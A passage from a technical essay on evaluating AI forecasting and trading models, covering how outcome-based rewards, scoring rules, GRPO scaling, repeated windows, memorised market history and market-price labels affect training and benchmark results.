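Suppose a developer trains a model on the launch question, whose hidden probability is 0.7. The model makes eight attempts. In seven, it looks up the company's record and answers 0.7. In the eighth, it relies on the press release and answers 0.95. The reward is again the negative Brier score, and an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward across all eight.

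| | Launch succeeds | Launch fails | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for 0.95 | −0.0025 | −0.9025 | −0.27 |
| Advantage of each 0.7 | −0.011 | +0.052 | +0.008 |
| Advantage of 0.95 | +0.077 | −0.361 | −0.055 |

Because the rocket flies, training favours the careless trace, as it did with Model B. The usual algorithm applies a trace's advantage to every token in it, so the update reinforces both the number 0.95 and the decision to trust the press release.

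Grading more launches can correct this mistake. The careless trace scores 0.0875 more than the careful one after a success and 0.4125 less after a failure, so its total is higher only if more than 82.5% of launches succeed. The chance of that is 70% after one launch, 24% after four, 15% after ten and about 2% after 50.

A training set usually has thousands of questions, which is enough to discourage a general habit such as believing press releases. But some ways of reasoning are useful only for one kind of event. A model might need to learn how much to infer from a preliminary test of a new rocket, or how polls translate into seats under an unusual voting system. If the training set has only four questions of that kind, there is a good chance that lucky guesses will reinforce bad reasoning. Even a hundred questions about one election may be little better than one, because their outcomes are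 related.

The developer can't fix this by training on the same questions again or by sampling extra attempts at each one. The rocket launch has the same outcome on every pass. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained their model on each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting, in effect teaching the model what had happened.

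### Why right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing

Many developers give a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out that this encourages overconfident guessing. A model that says it doesn't know gets 0, the same as for a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward.

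In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a possible case of outcome grading rewarding lucky guesses. They trained four models to explain and then judge whether an image was persuasive, with a reward only for the right verdict. About half the test images were persuasive. One model, Phi-3.5-Vision, tended to label images persuasive even before training. After training, it identified 94% of the persuasive images instead of 77%, mostly because it labelled more images persuasive overall. Its accuracy averaged over the two kinds of image fell from 56.9% to 55.3%. The other three models became more accurate.

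Group-based training can also give the largest push to the most doubtful answers. The standard algorithm, GRPO, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With a right-or-wrong reward, if k out of G attempts are right, the advantage of each right one is

√((G − k)/k).

When GRPO training rewards 32 attempts at a question only for a right final answer, each right answer gets an advantage (its weight in the training update) of 0.18 if 31 attempts are right, 1 if 16 are right, and 5.6 if only one is. Schumann and Riezler found that these lone right answers are the most likely to rest on bad reasoning. On a question with five options, 32 blind guesses would produce about six right answers, so one right answer out of 32 suggests the model can't solve the question.

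They therefore estimate the probability that the model's true success rate is better than guessing, and reduce the advantage when that probability is low. When one of 32 answers to a five-option question is right, their formula gives a probability of about 0.6%. In their experiments, the change led to more traces with correct reasoning and higher accuracy. The same change would be riskier in forecasting, because if one trace out of 32 ends in Yes and the event happens, that trace may have been lucky, or it may have been the only one in which the model found an important article.

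Damani and colleagues change the reward itself. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), asks the model for an answer and a confidence q that the answer is right. The reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the model does best by reporting q = p. Its expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right. On the launch question, answering Yes with 70% confidence has an expected reward of 0.49, compared with 0.43 for Yes with 95% confidence and 0.09 for No with 30% confidence. A model can still guess under this rule, but it does best by reporting how uncertain it is.

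The second part of that result is less obvious than it looks, because it fails for some proper scoring rules. Suppose the developer replaces the Brier term with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. A model that reports its confidence honestly then expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer, plus the logarithmic score of its stated confidence. If it states its confidence accurately, its expected reward is −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right and zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence than to give its best answer, unless that answer had at least about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues show that adding a proper scoring rule to the correctness reward works with any bounded rule, given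 a suitable weight on correctness, but this result does not cover the logarithmic score because it is unbounded.

One test of RLCR used a model with 7 billion parameters and questions that require several documents, some of which had been removed. Training with the right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, and RLCR raised it to 62.1%. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.37 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 with RLCR. A model that was right 63% of the time and always stated 100% confidence would also have an error of 0.37.

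On six other sets of questions, which were unfamiliar to the model, calibration error was 0.40 with no training. Right-or-wrong training raised it to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21.

These questions all had fixed answers. The model was uncertain because it lacked information or ability, and chance events didn't affect whether good reasoning earned a good grade. In forecasting, RLCR gives the right incentive on average, but luck can still affect the reward at any single training step. If the launch succeeds, answering Yes with 95% confidence earns 0.998, while answering Yes with 70% confidence earns 0.91.

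### What happens when developers train on Brier scores

Training on outcomes does improve forecasts. Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and later added 100,000 automatically generated ones. They tested it on 1,265 questions whose forecast dates all fell after the last training question had resolved. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.215. Their best version, which combined seven forecasts per question, scored 0.190, compared with 0.202 for o1, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The market price scored 0.151, so their best version closed about two fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market.

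Some of that gain may come from combining seven forecasts, which reduces error without any training. But another version, trained on the same larger set with a different algorithm, scored 0.192. The 2026 study by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, described earlier, found a similar improvement from training on Brier scores.

The 2025 study also simulated a one-share bet on every test question. The trained model would have made $52 and o1 $39. If the market's prices are roughly right and the questions are independent, luck alone gives each total a standard deviation of about $14. The profit is therefore unlikely to be pure luck, but the $13 lead over o1 is weak evidence that the trained model is better at trading.

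These results don't show that the model's reasoning improved along with its forecasts. Because the reward depended only on the final probability, some traces in one run switched between English and Chinese or broke off into ungrammatical fragments. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish, out-of-place foreign text and missing explanations, in effect a crude process grade. Gibberish became less common but didn't disappear.

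A more serious problem was a drift towards extreme probabilities. With standard GRPO and no safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For example, the model gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at an event with Emmanuel Macron, after reasoning that this was very unlikely. When Turtel and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the share of extreme forecasts was 7.9%. With safeguards and the larger training set, it was 13.1%.

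The eight launch traces show why dividing by the standard deviation matters. Without the division, the careless 0.95 trace has an advantage of +0.077 after a success and −0.361 after a failure. The launch succeeds 70% of the time, but the loss after a failure is large enough to make the expected advantage negative, which discourages overconfidence. The rewards are also more spread out after a failure, so the division makes the two advantages equal in size, at +2.65 and −2.65. The expected advantage is then 0.7 × 2.65 − 0.3 × 2.65, or +1.06, so training rewards the overconfidence.

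In a group with only two different forecasts, the scaled update depends only on which forecast scored better, not on the size of the difference. The higher forecast therefore has a positive expected advantage whenever the event is more likely than not, even if that forecast is 1.0. The effect is weaker in a more varied group. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.7 and the eight answers are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The expected advantage of answering 0.95 is −0.03 without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores and +0.25 with it. The expected advantage of answering 0.7 is +0.24 with the division, so training barely distinguishes between the two answers. The Brier score is still proper, but the algorithm no longer maximises its average.

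Extreme forecasts are a problem only when the evidence doesn't support them, as in a trace from the 2025 study that ended with a probability of 1 "unless I'm missing something". In Chai and colleagues' test, the market gave one side more than an 80% chance on 45% of questions, and that side won 95% of the time. GPT-5.5 was that confident on fewer questions, 34%, but was right on only 79% of them.

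### Which scoring rule to use as a reward

Under every strictly proper rule, 0.7 is the best answer to the launch question. The rules differ in how severely they penalize a confident mistake, which affects how quickly training can overcome luck. The table compares 0.95 with 0.7 under three rules that Damani and colleagues list. The logarithmic reward is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The spherical reward divides that probability by √(q² + (1 − q)²), where q is the forecast.

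| Rule | Gain from 0.95 if launch succeeds | Loss if launch fails | Average loss | Launches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.31 | 1.79 | 0.32 | 69 |
| Brier | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 105 |
| Spherical | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 133 |

The last column uses the same standard as before, 80% power at the 5% level. The logarithmic rule needs the fewest launches because its penalty rises steeply as a forecast approaches certainty. This helps only with overconfidence. If the poor forecast is 0.45, equally far below 0.7, the logarithmic rule needs about 111 launches and the Brier score still needs 105.

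The logarithmic rule is also awkward as a training reward because a forecast of exactly 0 for an event that happens has an infinite penalty. The developer has to set a limit, and even then one surprising event can dominate an update. The Brier score can't be worse than 1, and Turtel and colleagues mention this cap as a reason they could safely stop dividing by the standard deviation. Without a limit like this, a model that sensibly forecast 0.01 could be pushed very far in the wrong direction when the unlikely event happened.

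Under all three rules, the 0.95 trace still gets the higher reward seven times out of ten. The choice of rule changes the size of its penalty in the other three cases.

### Lessons that models write after good and bad luck

Some agents learn from outcomes without any change to their weights, by writing a lesson after each run and reading it before later ones. In Nakayashiki's experiment with two office tools, described earlier, a lesson from a chance failure led models to pick the worse tool in 11.6% of the next runs, far more often than an irrelevant note did.

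The record should have prevented this, because a single failure hardly changes a record that long. It covered between 180 and 365 runs of each tool, with success rates of 80% to 93% for the better tool and 50% to 70% for the worse one. If a tool has succeeded in 209 of 240 runs, one more failure lowers its success rate from 87.1% to 86.7%.

Nakayashiki varied the failure and the lesson separately to isolate the effect of each. When models knew about the failure but read a lesson written after a success, they picked the worse tool 0.4% of the time. When they read the lesson from the failure but learned that the latest run had succeeded, they picked it 0.2% of the time. Their choice changed only when they both knew about the failure and read the lesson from it. Nakayashiki estimates this combined effect at 11.2 percentage points, after subtracting the corresponding difference for the irrelevant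 note. The effect was 4.2 points when the record included a statement that failures were independent and 18.1 points when it didn't.

Earlier bad luck clearly affected six of the models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3, and the largest effect was 35 points. For the three Claude and two GPT models, Nakayashiki could rule out an effect of 10 points or more. Each model read only its own lessons, so a large effect could mean that the model writes worse lessons or that it trusts them too much.

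Lucky successes had almost no effect. When the previous run had used the worse tool and happened to succeed, the lesson changed the next choice by 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5. Nakayashiki treats this as a limit on the size of the effect, not as proof that lucky successes do no harm. The result still contrasts with reinforcement learning, where a lucky success automatically makes the trace behind it more likely. Here, the record available to the models showed that the other tool was better.

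The instructions for writing lessons may explain part of the difference. Nakayashiki took them from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system that uses one instruction after a success and another after a failure. The failure instruction calls for recovery procedures, so the writer may recommend a change even when none is needed. The experiment wasn't designed to identify a mechanism, so this explanation is a guess.

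Nakayashiki tried two remedies. The first added three sentences telling the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. This reduced the rate of picking the worse tool after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second used the same instruction after successes and failures, and told the writer to say so if nothing needed to change. It reduced the rate to 3.1%, but because it made two changes at once, the result doesn't show which of them helped. Neither remedy met Nakayashiki's preset standard for reducing harm in every affected model.

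The models in this experiment read one lesson and made one choice. If an agent keeps hundreds of lessons, a bad one might have less effect, or the agent might avoid the better tool and never get the successes that would correct the lesson.

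## Scoring over many windows and horizons

A grader can avoid relying on a single forecast or trade by collecting more scores, usually from the same model at other times. The grader can score the model over more windows (stretches of time) or at more horizons (gaps between a decision and its score). How much this helps depends on what changes between scores.

### Three ways to collect more scores

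A grader can run the same model from many start dates:

1. Fix the model, its instructions and its tools.
2. Choose the start dates and the length of the windows.
3. At each start date, give the model only what was available by then, and let it forecast or trade until the window ends.
4. Score each window separately and average the scores.

Scoring over many windows averages out the luck of a particular period, such as a month when technology shares happened to rise sharply, as long as the windows contain different events.

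Another option is to score one decision at several horizons:

1. Record the decision, for example to buy a certain share on 1 March.
2. Measure the result after 5, 10 and 20 trading days.
3. Average the three results or report them side by side.

This averages out the effect of the price on any one day. But all three results still depend on one decision about one company, so a surprise lawsuit in the first week would affect them all. Short horizons can also penalize good reasoning. If the model bought the share because it expected a merger to close within a month, the 5-day result is hardly relevant.

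Finally, a grader can score repeated forecasts of one question as it nears resolution:

1. Ask the model the same question every day until the answer is known.
2. Score every forecast against that one outcome.
3. Average the scores.

Scoring over many windows and horizons averages out the model's own sampling noise and the effect of asking on an arbitrary date. It also rewards models that update well. It doesn't remove luck in the outcome, as the rocket launch shows. Suppose the question is open for 100 days and the preliminary test takes place after day 60. Model A answers 0.7 until then, and afterwards 0.8 if the test went well or 0.4 if it went badly. Model B answers 0.9 throughout. Averaged over the 100 days, A's expected Brier score improves from 0.21 to about 0.20 and B's stays at 0.25, so A's expected advantage grows slightly. But there is still a 70% chance that the rocket flies,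 in which case B scores better on all 100 days.

### The effective number of windows

The effective sample size formula, used earlier for questions about one election, also applies to windows. If the scores of n windows have an average correlation of r, then n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r). Five windows with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent windows. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

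Scores at several horizons are correlated because the longer periods contain the shorter ones. If daily price changes are independent, the correlation between a 5-day and a 20-day return is √(5/20) = 0.5. For 5 and 10 days, or 10 and 20, it is 0.71. These three correlations average 0.64, so the results at the three horizons are worth about 1.3 independent results.

Overlapping windows have the same problem. Suppose a grader has 80 days of prices and starts a new 10-day trade every day. That produces 71 completed trades, but neighbouring trades share nine of their ten days, so the data contain only about eight independent periods (80 divided by 10). A grader who treats the 71 trades as independent will calculate a standard error about three times too small.

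Repeated forecasts of the same outcome can produce even larger counts. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models with web search estimate 16 US economic indicators every hour until the official figures came out. One of their tests placed a simulated $1 bet on the range containing each estimate, at prediction-market prices. GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets on the March figure for economic growth. Zhao and colleagues stress that the result combines all these bets, but a single release settled them all. The bets do show whether GPT-5 got ahead of the market early, but they protect against a lucky figure only about as well as one bet would.

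The same study shows that rankings can depend on the horizon. Zhao and colleagues compared the models with Bloomberg's survey of economists on economic releases from December 2025 to May 2026, giving more weight to indicators that usually move share prices. A score of zero means a tie with the economists, and higher is better.

| | Last forecast before release | Median forecast on the day before |
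|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.004 | −0.017 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | −0.132 |
| ARIMA, a statistical baseline | −0.118 | −0.118 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | −0.168 |

The top two models swap places, and Claude falls below a baseline that only extrapolates past values. The swap is weak evidence of a real change, because the 90% interval for Qwen3-235B's day-before score runs from −0.033 to 0.009, which includes GPT-5's score. The interval also covers only uncertainty in the weights, not luck in the economic figures. Claude's drop is much larger. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its last forecasts used late information, which a median over the previous day dilutes. An average over both horizons would have hidden the drop, so it's better to report the two scores separately.

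### Fifty days of trading

Trading tests usually report the Sharpe ratio, which compares a strategy's average return with how much its returns vary. The standard annualised version is:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / (standard deviation of returns) × √N

*AlphaForgeBench* (2026) uses this formula to score trading strategies that language models write. N is the number of periods in a year, which is about 252 for daily returns. A strategy that beats cash by an average of 0.1% a day, with a standard deviation of 1%, has a ratio of 0.1 × √252, or about 1.6.

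The ratio is very noisy over short periods. After T days, the average daily return has a standard error of one standard deviation divided by √T. Dividing by the standard deviation and annualising gives

standard error of the Sharpe ratio ≈ √(252/T),

assuming independent daily returns and a modest ratio. For 50 trading days this is about 2.2. If the strategy above had earned its 1.6 over 50 days, the 95% interval would run from about −2.8 to 6.0.

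If 21 strategies had no skill and their luck were independent and normally distributed, the best measured ratio would be, on average, 1.9 standard errors above zero, or about 4. Distinguishing a true ratio of 1 from zero takes nearly eight years of returns (2.8²) at the 80% power and 5% significance level used for the launches.

### Live trading benchmarks

LiveTradeBench had almost exactly these dimensions. It ran 21 models for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025, and their Sharpe ratios on US shares ranged from 0.60 to 2.64. That range is much narrower than it would be for independent strategies, because luck affected the models in mostly the same way. They all chose among the same 15 companies and couldn't bet on prices falling. If their daily returns had a correlation of about 0.92, luck alone would produce a spread of this size.

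All 21 models made money on shares, which is weak evidence of skill for the same reason. They also traded on Polymarket, where their ratios barely correlated with their ratios on shares. Skill in one market may not carry over to the other, but this much noise could also hide a real connection.

Agent Market Arena reported two months of live trading, August and September 2025, in two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. It combined four agent designs with five models, and the design appeared to matter more than the model. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that one design produced identical results with every model and that the benchmark reports too little about how results vary between runs. Four assets over two months are also a small sample for a general claim about agent design. LiveTradeBench leaves out fees and the gap between buying and selling prices.

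In *STOCKBENCH*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) replayed recent market history instead of testing models live. They gave 13 models $100,000 each to invest in 20 large US companies over 82 trading days, from March to June 2025. They chose dates after the main models' knowledge cut-offs and ran each model three times. Average returns ranged from −2.8% to 2.5%. Buying equal amounts of all 20 shares and holding them returned 0.4%, and eight models beat that.

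Some of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. GPT-OSS-120B's returns had a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points, so its three-run average has a standard error of about 2.3 points, which doesn't include the effect of market luck. Returns also varied with the number of shares available. Kimi-K2, which ranked first overall, lost 4.6% when it had five shares to choose from, gained 3.2% with ten, and lost 0.5% with 30.

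### Longer tests of published strategies

Many published tests are about as short as the live ones. Xu, Wang and colleagues reviewed 18 papers on trading with language models. Of the ten that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test of a year or longer.

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) built FINSABER to test such results over longer periods. They started with the original test conditions for FinMem, an agent with a layered memory whose reported results were strong on a few well-known shares between October 2022 and April 2023. They then extended the test to 2004–2024, or as far back as each share's history allowed.

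FinMem's published Sharpe ratio on Tesla was 2.68. When Li and colleagues reran FinMem over the same six months, they got 0.93 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.40 with GPT-4o, while holding the share gave −0.34. Over the long period, FinMem's ratio was 0.64 and holding the share gave 0.63. On Netflix, FinMem did worse than holding (0.29 compared with 0.62).

A six-month ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, so FinMem's figures of 2.68 and 0.64 are statistically compatible. The short test contained very little information, so the fall doesn't mean that FinMem had an advantage and lost it. The failed reruns are a separate problem because they covered the same dates and therefore had the same market luck.

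People also already knew that Tesla and Netflix shares had done well. To avoid picking winners, Li and colleagues drew companies from historical lists of the S&P 500, including those that later left the stock market, and chose new ones for each window. With five random companies per window and 91 in total, holding the shares had an average ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent, another published agent, and −0.25 for FinMem. Holding also did best when the system picked companies with strong recent returns or low volatility.

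The differences between holding and the two agents were statistically significant in all three comparisons, with p-values from 0.000003 to 0.012. Shares in the same window tend to move together, so the smallest p-values probably overstate the certainty. For companies with strong recent returns, FinAgent had the highest annual return, 14.0% compared with 9.9% for holding, but it took more risk relative to that return. Neither agent showed a statistically significant gain beyond what its exposure to the market would predict.

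FINSABER is good evidence against the specific claims made for FinMem and FinAgent. It used models from 2024, so it can't settle how well newer ones trade.

### When the model remembers the window

Scoring a model on twenty years of prices reduces noise, but nearly all of those years lie before the model's knowledge cut-off. Its training data may include which companies prospered and when markets crashed. *Going Live with DeepFund for Real-Time Fund Investment Benchmarking* (2025) calls this the "time travel problem". Li et al. (2025) tested for it and found that GPT-4o and similar models answered questions about past market moves correctly more than 85% of the time. When they trained a model on additional financial data, it did better on the data it was trained on and much worse on new data.

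Adding old windows makes this error harder to notice, because averaging reduces only errors that vary from window to window. Suppose a model has no trading skill, but its memories give it a Sharpe ratio of 1 in any year before the cut-off. Over 16 such years the standard error is 0.25, so the model's Sharpe ratio is four standard errors above zero and it appears to have skill.

Trading costs also recur in every window. Xu, Wang and colleagues cite a one-year reproduction of the TradingAgents system in which the Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. An evaluator can estimate costs and subtract them, but it is much harder to do this for the effect of memory.

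This objection does not undermine FINSABER's negative result, because memory should have helped the agents and they still did worse than holding the shares. A positive result from the same 20 years would have been much harder to interpret.

Using only dates after the cut-off solves the memory problem but leaves few windows. A year after the cut-off, the standard error of the Sharpe ratio is still 1.0, and by then developers have usually released a newer model with a later cut-off. A drop in performance after the cut-off doesn't prove the model was relying on memory, since market conditions may have changed at the same time. Researchers can also train models only on text from before a chosen date, if the text is reliably dated.

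### Hiding names and dates

In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to make old windows usable by hiding which periods they were. Their benchmark, KTD-Fin, covers the 300 large Chinese companies in the CSI 300 index. Agents see prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, but no news or company accounts.

The benchmark has four versions. One shows real company codes and dates, one hides the codes, one hides the dates, and one hides both. In the fully masked version, a company might appear as "asset_0006" and a date as a day number. When an agent asks a tool about asset_0006, the software looks up the real company and puts the alias back before answering. The returns and other figures stay the same. The aliases change between runs.

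To check the masking, Zhu and colleagues gave ten models 200 masked samples and asked them to identify the company and date. The best model had the right company among its five guesses 10.2% of the time. Counting a date as correct if it was within seven trading days, no model got both the company and the date right more than 1.5% of the time. This is reassuring, though a model that can't name a company might still recognise a pattern it has seen before.

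Zhu and colleagues tested all four versions on one model, Step-3.5-Flash, over ten windows of about 43 trading days each. With real codes, the model's stated reasons for its purchases included facts that weren't in the data, such as one company being a "liquor leader" and another's price jump on 18 October. With everything masked, its stated reasons were about rankings, recent returns and volatility instead.

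Its returns hardly changed without real names and dates. When it could use research tools, its median return was −2.11% with them and −1.83% without them. When it received a fixed table of figures, the returns were −3.61% and −3.76%. In a third setting, it saw company identifiers but no market data. It traded and lost 0.16% when the names were real, but held only cash when they were masked.

So names alone were enough to make the model trade, but there's no sign that it made money from what it remembered. Index returns ranged from −6.5% to 24.3% across these windows, so the test could easily have missed a small benefit. A stronger model might also remember more, or use what it remembers better.

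Ten models then traded in the fully masked version for 548 trading days, from January 2024 to April 2026. The index rose by 36.9%, and five models beat it. The best, Qwen3.6-Plus, gained 85.3%. Zhu and colleagues split each model's returns into three parts:

portfolio return = common market return + return from style + return from stock selection.

Style here means a general tendency, such as buying volatile shares or shares that have recently risen. Qwen's average return across runs was made up of 41.8 percentage points from the market, 29.2 from style and −0.7 from selection. These add up to 70.3, which differs from the headline 85.3% because that figure is a median. Nine of the ten models had negative returns from selection. The exception was Claude Opus 4.7, with 0.2 points, and the worst was Kimi-K2.6, with −77.8.

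Separating out market and style effects removes luck that many portfolios share, much as pairing does for forecasts. Without this step, Qwen's 85.3% looks like skill at picking companies. Even its lead over the index is uncertain. Its information ratio, which is like a Sharpe ratio for returns above the index, was 0.48 over 548 days, with a standard error of about 0.68.

### Changing markets and chosen windows

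An average over many windows is most useful when the strategy works about equally well in all of them. Li and colleagues found that the agents in FINSABER were too cautious in rising markets and took heavy losses in falling ones. The agents' average therefore depends on how many of the windows had rising markets. That average, even if it covers many years, may not predict well how they would perform in a future period with a different mix of rising and falling markets.

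Testing separate periods helps, but collecting enough of them takes a long time. *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (2026) had a model rank investment factors (characteristics that groups of shares have in common) using only data available at the time. Over three separate 12-month windows, the average monthly correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.13. The study describes this as a positive signal from too little data.

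The choice of windows can also create an apparent advantage. Suppose a developer tests an unskilled strategy over ten separate half-years and publishes only the best result. Each ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, and the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard errors above zero, so the published ratio would average about 2.2. Li and colleagues suspect that some published advantages came from favourable periods, and found that adding two months to a short test could change the results substantially. A developer who chose the dates in good faith and got lucky would produce the same pattern.

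Choosing settings by their test results has the same effect. FinMem's developers chose its risk setting by which one earned the most during the test. If a developer tries four prompts with three memory settings and runs each combination five times, there are 12 strategies but 60 results. Xu, Wang and colleagues note that choosing by the average of five runs means picking from 12, while choosing the best single run means picking from many more. The five runs cover the same market period, so they don't count as five windows.

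One correction is the deflated Sharpe ratio, which compares the winner with the best result expected from luck alone. For 21 independent strategies over 50 days, that threshold is about 4.2. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 5 would be only about a third of a standard error above it. Its deflated ratio would be a probability of about 0.63, well below the usual 0.95. The full calculation also adjusts for lopsided returns and extreme days.

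Another method divides the history into blocks, picks the best strategy on half of them and checks how it ranks on the other half. Repeating this for every split shows how often the winner falls below the median in the second half of the test. Both methods need records of the strategies the developer tried and rejected. Xu, Wang and colleagues found neither calculation in the papers they reviewed. Choosing the windows in advance and publishing all of them is simpler, and it prevents the problem instead of correcting for it.

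### A good average and a sound trace

Scoring over many windows measures the average result of a policy, meaning a particular model with particular instructions and tools. Suppose a grader collects enough independent windows to establish that a trading agent has a true Sharpe ratio of 1. If its daily returns are normally distributed, the agent still makes money on only about 52.5% of days, so a profit on one day is almost no evidence that its reasoning that day was sound.

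The average can also be the same for very different reasoning. Step-3.5-Flash earned about the same whether it relied on a company's reputation or on rankings of recent returns, so a grader who saw only the returns couldn't have told which kind of reasoning the trace contained.

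## Labels and checks that do not need the final outcome

Scoring a model over many windows still means waiting for each window to end. That can take years for a question about 2028, and some questions never get an answer. A grader can instead use a stand-in label, such as a prediction market price, in place of the final outcome. A grader can also check whether a model's forecasts agree with each other or with those of other forecasters.

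### Three estimates of the hidden probability

In the launch question described earlier, the hidden probability in December is 0.7. The preliminary test in February goes well with probability π = 0.75. The chance of success is β = 0.8 after a good test and α = 0.4 after a bad one.

Lee and colleagues use this model to compare three possible labels for the December question: the market price in December, the market price after the test, and the outcome. If traders know π, α and β exactly, all three labels equal 0.7 on average, but they differ in how far a single label tends to be from 0.7.

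| Label | Possible values | Average squared error for one launch |
|---|---|---|
| December price | 0.7 | 0 |
| Price after the test | 0.8 or 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Outcome | 1 or 0 | 0.21 |

The price after the test is affected by luck in the test but not by luck in the flight, which is where most of the luck comes from.

Real traders make mistakes. If they think a good test has only an even chance, the December price is 0.6, which has a squared error of 0.01. For one launch, that is still a much better label than the outcome. But if traders make the same mistake about every launch of this kind, the average price stays at 0.6, while the average outcome gets closer to 0.7 as launches accumulate. After n launches, the average outcome has an expected squared error of 0.21/n, so it is the better guide once there are more than 21 launches.

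In this example, the price after the test is better still. Traders no longer have to guess how the test will go, so their mistake about π disappears, and the average of n such prices has an expected squared error of 0.03/n. From the fourth launch on, this is lower than the error from using December prices, and it is lower than the error from using outcomes at any number of launches.

A later price doesn't help if traders are wrong about something the test can't settle. Suppose they know π but think β is 0.7. The December price is then 0.625. The later price is either 0.7 or 0.4 but also averages 0.625, so waiting for the test adds noise without correcting the error.

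Lee and colleagues simulated this trade-off. They gave the traders' estimates of π, α and β two kinds of error, one that persists across similar events and one that depends on who happens to be trading. Early prices gave the best estimates when there were few events, and outcomes gave the best estimates when there were many. For numbers of events in between, the later price was sometimes best, particularly when traders had badly misjudged π. When the persistent error was larger, outcomes overtook prices with fewer events.

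They chose the error sizes to illustrate these patterns, so a developer can't use the simulation to work out how many cases are enough in practice. That number depends heavily on the persistent error b, because outcomes become a better check than the price after about p(1 − p)/b² cases. For the launch, that is 21 cases if the price is off by 0.1, 84 if it is off by 0.05, and 525 if it is off by 0.02. A new rocket with four launches has far too few cases even for the largest of these errors.

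### Training on prices

Suppose a developer scores forecasts by their squared distance from the December price of 0.6, where lower is better. Model A answers 0.7 and scores 0.01, while Model B answers 0.9 and scores 0.09, so A wins whether or not the rocket flies. If the developer used outcomes as labels instead, B would win seven times out of ten.

However, a model that answers 0.6 gets a perfect score, even though A's answer is the correct one. A developer who uses only prices trains the model to predict the price, and the easiest way to do that is to find the price online and copy it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to train a model to beat the market this way.

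How much this matters depends on how good the model already is. In Turtel and colleagues' 2025 test, the best trained model still performed much worse than the market, so a model that had learned to reach the market price by reasoning would have been a clear improvement. For a model that is already as good as the market, price labels mostly hinder further improvement.

Most questions also have no market, and the prices that do exist vary in quality. When a market has few traders, its price may be little more than one person's guess. Lee and colleagues suggest giving such prices less weight.

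When a question has a market but hasn't resolved yet, Lee and colleagues suggest using a later market price as the label for an earlier forecast. If the market is well calibrated and the price has reached 0.97, treating the answer as Yes will be right about 97% of the time. Without a market, the model's own later forecast could serve as the label, because by then it can search more recent news. This would work even for vague questions, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching. But I expect it to work poorly for errors of judgement, because a model that relies too heavily on press releases in December will probably still do so in March.

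### Mixing prices with outcomes

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of label in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. According to Lee and colleagues, a forecast counted as correct if it lay between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. For a price of 0.6, the correct range is 0.6 to 0.75 if the launch succeeds and 0.45 to 0.6 if it fails. The method also left out markets with few participants.

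Under this rule, Model B's 0.9 never counts as correct, so Model B isn't rewarded for a lucky launch. Model A's 0.7 counts 70% of the time. The rule rewards a model for disagreeing with the price in the right direction, but not for disagreeing by the right amount. An answer of 0.61 counts as often as 0.7, and an answer of 0.9 would never count even if the hidden probability were 0.9.

A developer could also use a weighted average of the price and the outcome. At 21 launches, the price of 0.6 and the average outcome both have an expected squared error of 0.01. The average of the two has an expected squared error of only 0.005, because it halves both the traders' mistake and the effect of luck. The best weight on the price is

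(p(1 − p)/n) / (p(1 − p)/n + b²),

which for the launch is 95% with one case, 50% with 21 and 17% with 100. Unfortunately, nobody knows b, and any fixed weight leaves some of the traders' mistake in the label. With equal weights, the forecast that earns the best expected score is 0.65, not 0.7.

Lee and colleagues similarly propose keeping the outcome as the reward but adding a penalty for straying from the market price. The penalty would be smaller in thin markets.

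### Learning before the question resolves

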